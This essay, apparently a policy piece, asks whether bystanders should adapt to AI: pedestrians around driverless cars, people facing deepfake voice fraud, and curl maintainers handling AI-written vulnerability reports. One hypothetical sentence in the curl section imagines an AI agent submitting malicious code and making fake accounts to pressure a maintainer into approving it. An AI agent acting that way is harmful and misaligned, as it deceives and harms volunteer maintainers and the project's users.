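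Bystanders' most basic complaint about having to adapt to machines is that they never agreed to it. In 2020, an expert group advising the European Commission on the ethics of driverless vehicles recommended that the vehicles adapt their behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists instead of expecting those people to adapt to new dangers. The best reply to the complaint is that nobody agrees individually to other people's cars either. Elected lawmakers decide for everyone, because a city couldn't function if every resident had a veto. This reply is fair when lawmakers really have decided. It doesn't justify an engineer's assumption that no child will run out from behind a van faster than two metres per second, because voters haven't heard of it.

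Bystanders may also get little in return for adapting. A company whose robotaxis replace human drivers can reasonably answer that safer cars benefit everyone on the street, and that a neighbour who can't drive may finally be able to get around. This argument is weaker for pavement robots, which may take a van off the road but put a new obstacle in the way of pedestrians. A company could make the exchange fairer by paying for something bystanders need, such as dropped kerbs.

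Some people can't adapt, including the children, blind people and wheelchair users in earlier examples. Lawmakers could exempt them from fines for failing to adapt, as they exempt some people from wearing seat belts on medical grounds. But the exemption wouldn't protect them from a car designed to rely on them adapting. Although a police officer can read a medical certificate, a car often can't tell whether the person stepping off the kerb is exempt. It therefore has to be safe around anyone who might be, which in practice means everyone.

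Traffic lights limit people's free use of their streets, so anyone who objects to losing that freedom has to explain why they accept the lights. Most people accept them because they stop cars as well as pedestrians, so everyone waits and gets a turn. That reason doesn't justify demanding that only pedestrians wait.

Even a demand that seems fair now may be hard to withdraw later. California took almost a century to relax the kind of jaywalking rule that Los Angeles adopted in the 1920s. Lawmakers can guard against this by making a new rule expire on a set date unless they vote to renew it. This works for rules and painted lines, but fences stay up until someone pays to remove them.

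Given these arguments, a request seems fair if most people can meet it with little trouble, if the company couldn't achieve the same safety about as cheaply by changing the machine, and if voters can revoke it. Above all, people who don't comply must be no less safe than they were before anyone asked, because otherwise those who can't adapt would face more danger for everyone else's convenience.

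### Four requests

Whether it is fair to ask people to cross only at marked places depends on how far away the crossing is. In Tempe, the nearest crosswalk was more than 100 metres from where Elaine Herzberg crossed. Walking there and back on the other side takes about three minutes, so someone who did it twice a day would lose about 35 hours a year. A car would lose the same three minutes by driving past eight kilometres of parked vehicles at 20 miles an hour instead of 25. With a crossing every 100 metres, the average detour for someone going straight across would fall to about 40 seconds. A city could then reasonably ask people to use the crossings on a fast, busy road, where human drivers are a danger too.

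Even with a rule about where people may cross, the cars would still have to expect people to cross elsewhere. A company whose cars can stop for jaywalkers has much less to gain from the rule. Fewer people would step out, but on a quiet street that would save each car only a fraction of a second, which doesn't justify sending anyone on a detour.

Learning what a new light on a car means takes little effort, and someone who ignores the light and watches for braking is as safe as before. So it is fair for a maker to add the light and tell the public what it means. It would be unfair to blame a pedestrian who hadn't learned this, especially a visitor or someone who can't see the light.

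The people most at risk are those who respond as the maker hoped, like the participants in Leeds who walked out at a false signal because they had learned to trust the light. A maker that teaches people to rely on a signal has a duty to make it reliable and keep its meaning fairly stable. If a software update changes the light's meaning from "the car is yielding" to "the car has detected you", pedestrians who learned the old meaning are in more danger than those who never learned any.

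Asking people to carry a beacon can be fair if it is optional. A cyclist who wants cars to know about her before a blind corner can buy one, and nobody else is worse off as long as the cars never drive faster because they receive no signal. A legal requirement would be much harder to defend. People would have to pay for a device, keep it charged, and broadcast their location even if they didn't want to. The requirement would also cover toddlers, who can't be expected to remember a beacon.

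Even when carrying a beacon is voluntary, people can be penalized for going without one. Suppose a car hits a cyclist who owns a beacon but left it at home, and her injuries are worth $100,000. If a California court decided that a careful cyclist would have carried it and put 20% of the blame on her, she would lose $20,000. Once beacons became common, insurers and carmakers would have a strong financial reason to argue for this. Lawmakers who want beacons to remain a choice should therefore say in advance that going without one never reduces a victim's compensation.

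Asking people to stay behind a roadside fence might cause worse problems than waiting at its gates. If a gate opened for 20 seconds in every minute, someone who arrived at a random moment would wait 13 seconds on average, which is no worse than at many traffic lights. But between the gates, people couldn't cross to a shop, get out of a parked car on the far side or step off the pavement to get around a crowd. Anyone who climbed over would face cars designed for a road without pedestrians. After ten years, the buildings and bus stops along the road would have changed to suit the fence.

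Fencing people off from machines can be fair where few people have a reason to be on foot, as on a motorway or a railway line, provided there are bridges or underpasses where people need to cross. It can also be fair in a warehouse, where the workers are trained and paid and can bargain over the arrangement through a union. A company whose cars need a fence should keep them off shopping streets.

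## Does the same question arise when the AI is software?

Like pedestrians, bystanders to AI software may have to change what they do because someone else chose to use it. A mother who gets a phone call in a cloned copy of her son's voice has to work out that the call is fake. A dental practice may have to defend its computers against attacks by AI agents, and volunteers who maintain free software may have to sort through AI-written reports of flaws in it.

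The comparison with streets is imperfect. A pedestrian can see a car and stay on the kerb until it has gone, but the mother can't see the model and can avoid it only by not answering her phone. A fraudster wants the voice to fool her and will try something else if she learns to spot it, whereas the maker of a driverless car wants it to avoid people. Waymo can correct all its cars with one update, but a company can't correct the copies of a model it has let anyone download.

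### Spotting fake voices and faces

A deepfake is a recording or image that AI has made or altered to seem authentic. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants and found that, overall, people didn't detect deepfakes significantly better than chance. An earlier version of the analysis, *As good as chance*, estimated accuracy for voices at 62%, but the interval ran from 38% to 83%, so the true average is very uncertain.

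*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports a much larger listening experiment than earlier ones, an online game in which 1,768 people judged whether clips of speech were real or fake. They recognised 71.2% of the fakes, close to the 72.9% in a similar game in 2021, but accepted only 64.1% of the genuine recordings as real, down from 72.7%. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of real speech.

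That is plausible, but the two games used different recordings. Two of the three collections of genuine speech in the newer game came out after 2021, and some of those clips may sound less natural. The steady figure for fakes is also misleading because it averages over 138 voice systems, many of them old. People caught only 61.3% of the fakes from commercial services, which fraudsters can easily use.

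Suspicion has a downside because most calls are genuine. Suppose one call in 1,000 is fake, and a woman judges calls as well as the players did. She catches the fake about seven times in ten, but she also doubts about 359 genuine calls, or roughly 500 for every fake she catches. The players knew that about half the clips were fake, so in practice she would probably doubt far fewer genuine calls and miss more fakes. *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026) cites research in which naive, inattentive listeners detected synthetic speech at close to chance.

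Her phone company could run a detector of AI-generated voices for her. Müller and Choong's detector was right 94.5% of the time, although such software often does worse on voices from systems it wasn't trained on. If it is equally accurate on genuine calls, it would wrongly flag about 55 of every 1,000.

Training people to spot AI-generated fakes helps somewhat. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, found that untrained people with ordinary face-recognition skills labelled only about 30% of synthetic faces as fake. About five minutes of training on typical errors, such as badly drawn hair, raised performance above chance. Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling the Mind Twice*, had 110 people judge 80 videos, told them the right answer after each one, and then showed them the same videos again.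 Accuracy rose from about 61% to 68%, and people became no more likely to call real videos fake. But they still got nearly a third wrong after being told every answer, so they would probably gain less on new videos.

In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) gave 1,200 Americans one of five short kinds of training or none, then tested them on images they hadn't seen in training. The training improved recognition of fakes by up to 13 percentage points. Some earlier training had made people doubt real images, but here trust in real images didn't fall significantly. With about 200 people in each group, though, the experiment could easily have missed a small loss of trust. The benefit was weaker two weeks later, according to *Digital literacy interventions can boost humans in discerning deepfakes*, a summary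 of the results. Several of the courses taught people to look for errors such as extra fingers. As image generators stop making those errors, people will have to learn new ones, as pedestrians might after a software update.

Recognising a fake doesn't always protect people from its influence. In *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026), participants watched a deepfake and then answered questions about whether the person in it was guilty. Most relied on the video even after an explicit warning that it was fake, although the framing of the task may explain part of this. The person shown committing a crime in a deepfake is also a bystander, and getting better at spotting fakes doesn't help her.

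The mother can protect herself better by hanging up and calling her son on his usual number. This works however good the fake is, so she doesn't need to know how far to trust her own hearing. The call takes a minute, but she has to remember to make it while a frightened voice is asking her for money.

### Attacks that good practice would stop

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using software that lets AI agents search for weaknesses, often with cheap models that anyone can download, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). None of the weaknesses was new, and the agency said good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

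The same amount of care gives less protection against AI agents than against people. Suppose a business has secured 999 of the 1,000 places where an attacker might get in. A person who tries 20 of them at random has a 2% chance of finding the open one. An AI agent that tries all 1,000 will find it. Each attack is then 50 times as likely to succeed, although the staff have done nothing differently.

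Good practice is also becoming more work. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the head of the NCSC as saying that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than 1,000 flaws in a month. Someone then has to install these fixes on every affected computer and check that nothing has stopped working. A bank has staff for this, but a dental practice may have only a part-time contractor. In an earlier assessment, reported in Electronic Specifier's *NCSC warns that AI will lead to more cyber attacks*, the NCSC warned that AI would widen the gap between organisations that can keep up and those that can't.

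Some organisations could have afforded better security but chose not to pay for it. NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed. A company that holds people's records owes them decent security whether or not attackers use AI, just as drivers owe it to others to keep to the speed limit. Its customers are less able to protect themselves, because they can't patch its computers and may not learn of a theft until long afterwards.

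Governments can take on some of the work. Futurescot reports that the NCSC is setting up a "Cyber Shield", which will use AI to identify and respond to threats across the UK. The plan focuses on attacks on national infrastructure, so it isn't clear how much it would help a dental practice.

### Reports that cost more to read than to write

Curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with many billions of installations. Six people, including project leader Daniel Stenberg, assess reports of security flaws in it, and the role is unpaid (Stenberg, 2026, *The 2026 curl team*).

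In 2025, worthless AI-written reports overwhelmed them. Some described crashes that had never happened in functions that didn't exist. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that these had stopped by April 2026, and that Stenberg was receiving more and more good reports, almost all produced with AI.

A driverless car usually needs less from the people around it as it improves, but curl's maintainers had more to do as the reports improved, because a good report takes longer to assess. Stenberg puts the time at hours to days per report in his slides for an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). That month, curl received about ten reports a day for several days, according to his *Daniel's week* of 24 October 2026. Even at two hours each, ten reports would take 20 hours a day, or more than three hours for each member of the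 team.

The curl team can't ignore vulnerability reports. Attackers with similar tools could find the same flaws, and if the team refuses to register a real flaw in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, someone else can get it registered on appeal. Since 26 October, the project has handled all but the most serious reports in public so that more people can help. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, acknowledges that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw "at the expense of existing curl users". Many of those users have probably never heard of curl, because it runs inside other products.

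People who send reports have little reason to hold back, because someone else has to review them. Stenberg's slides quote an example from Contrast Security, a software security company, in which an AI scan of one large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would take $128,000 worth of staff time. The company may have picked a dramatic case, but even a tenth of that labour would cost about 40 times as much as the scan. A business that scans its own software pays for both the scan and the review, whereas someone who scans curl pays only for the scan and leaves the review to curl's maintainers.

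The sender can sort the reports instead. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. The maintainers still had to deal with the 99 reports, but two large companies had already done the sorting and checking.

It is hard to say how common the problem is. Zorz describes a Linux Foundation survey in which 234 contributors and maintainers estimated that about a quarter of the code changes people submit are "low quality or AI-generated". That category includes good code written with AI, so the estimate doesn't measure how much of the code is bad. AI has also brought volunteers some help. In his *Daniel's week* of 5 December 2026, Stenberg writes that curl has had more first-time authors this year than in any other, and he thinks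 AI gave many of them the help and confidence they needed. The flaws that the reports describe were also already in curl, and fixing them makes its users safer.

An AI agent could also harm a maintainer directly, for instance by submitting malicious code to the project and making fake accounts to press for its approval.

### The case for relying on adaptation

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue that society should prepare for harmful uses of AI as well as try to prevent them by restricting who may build or use a model. They call this preparation adaptation, and define it as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability that has already spread to a given extent. They don't want to rely on restrictions alone because restrictions become less feasible as more developers can build a model, and because they block useful applications along with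 harmful ones.

"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" groups the possible measures by whether they avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. In the case of voice fraud, the threat of prison might deter some callers, a bank could delay unusual transfers, and a refund could replace the money a victim lost. None of these requires the person who gets the call to hear that the voice is fake. Societal adaptation is therefore broader than accommodation by bystanders, since banks, courts and governments can do much of it.

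A new AI capability first appears in a few leading models and becomes cheap and widely available later. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls the time in between an adaptation buffer. Her essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) argues that using this time to prepare is more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to stop the spread altogether. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* supports her argument by comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Controlling those weapons has taken decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It was feasible only because they need enriched uranium, which is a physical bottleneck, whereas anyone with a copy of an AI model can make another.

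A buffer before attackers get equally strong models is useful only if someone has time to prepare. In the first week of December 2026, an Anthropic scanning project sent curl 25 findings. It is sensible for a company with a strong model to look for flaws during the buffer, but curl's maintainers were preparing a release and postponed all 25. The flaws were minor, so the delay probably matters little. If they had been serious, the same few volunteers would have had to fix them before attackers caught up.

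### Who pays for it?

Critics can object that adaptation lets developers keep the revenue from AI while other people pay to protect themselves from it. Adaptation may also give developers less reason to be cautious. A company can more easily justify releasing a risky model if it expects clinics to patch their computers and families to screen their calls, just as a carmaker can more easily justify worse software if it expects pedestrians to stay on the kerb.

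Defenders of adaptation can reply that refusing to adapt wouldn't shift the burden to developers. Once criminals have a capable model on their own computers, a clinic that hasn't patched its systems gets hacked. Those who adapt also don't have to pay for it themselves. A government could tax AI developers to fund security for small organisations, and a company that scans free software could pay maintainers for the time they spend on its reports.

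The reply is convincing for capabilities that have already spread, although curl's team still does its assessments unpaid. It is much weaker when a company is deciding whether to release a model, because the company can still prevent the harm. A release is also harder to reverse than most decisions about cars, since a developer can't remove a dangerous ability from copies that people have already downloaded. The developer therefore has more reason than a carmaker to test for such abilities before release, and less excuse for leaving bystanders to cope with them.
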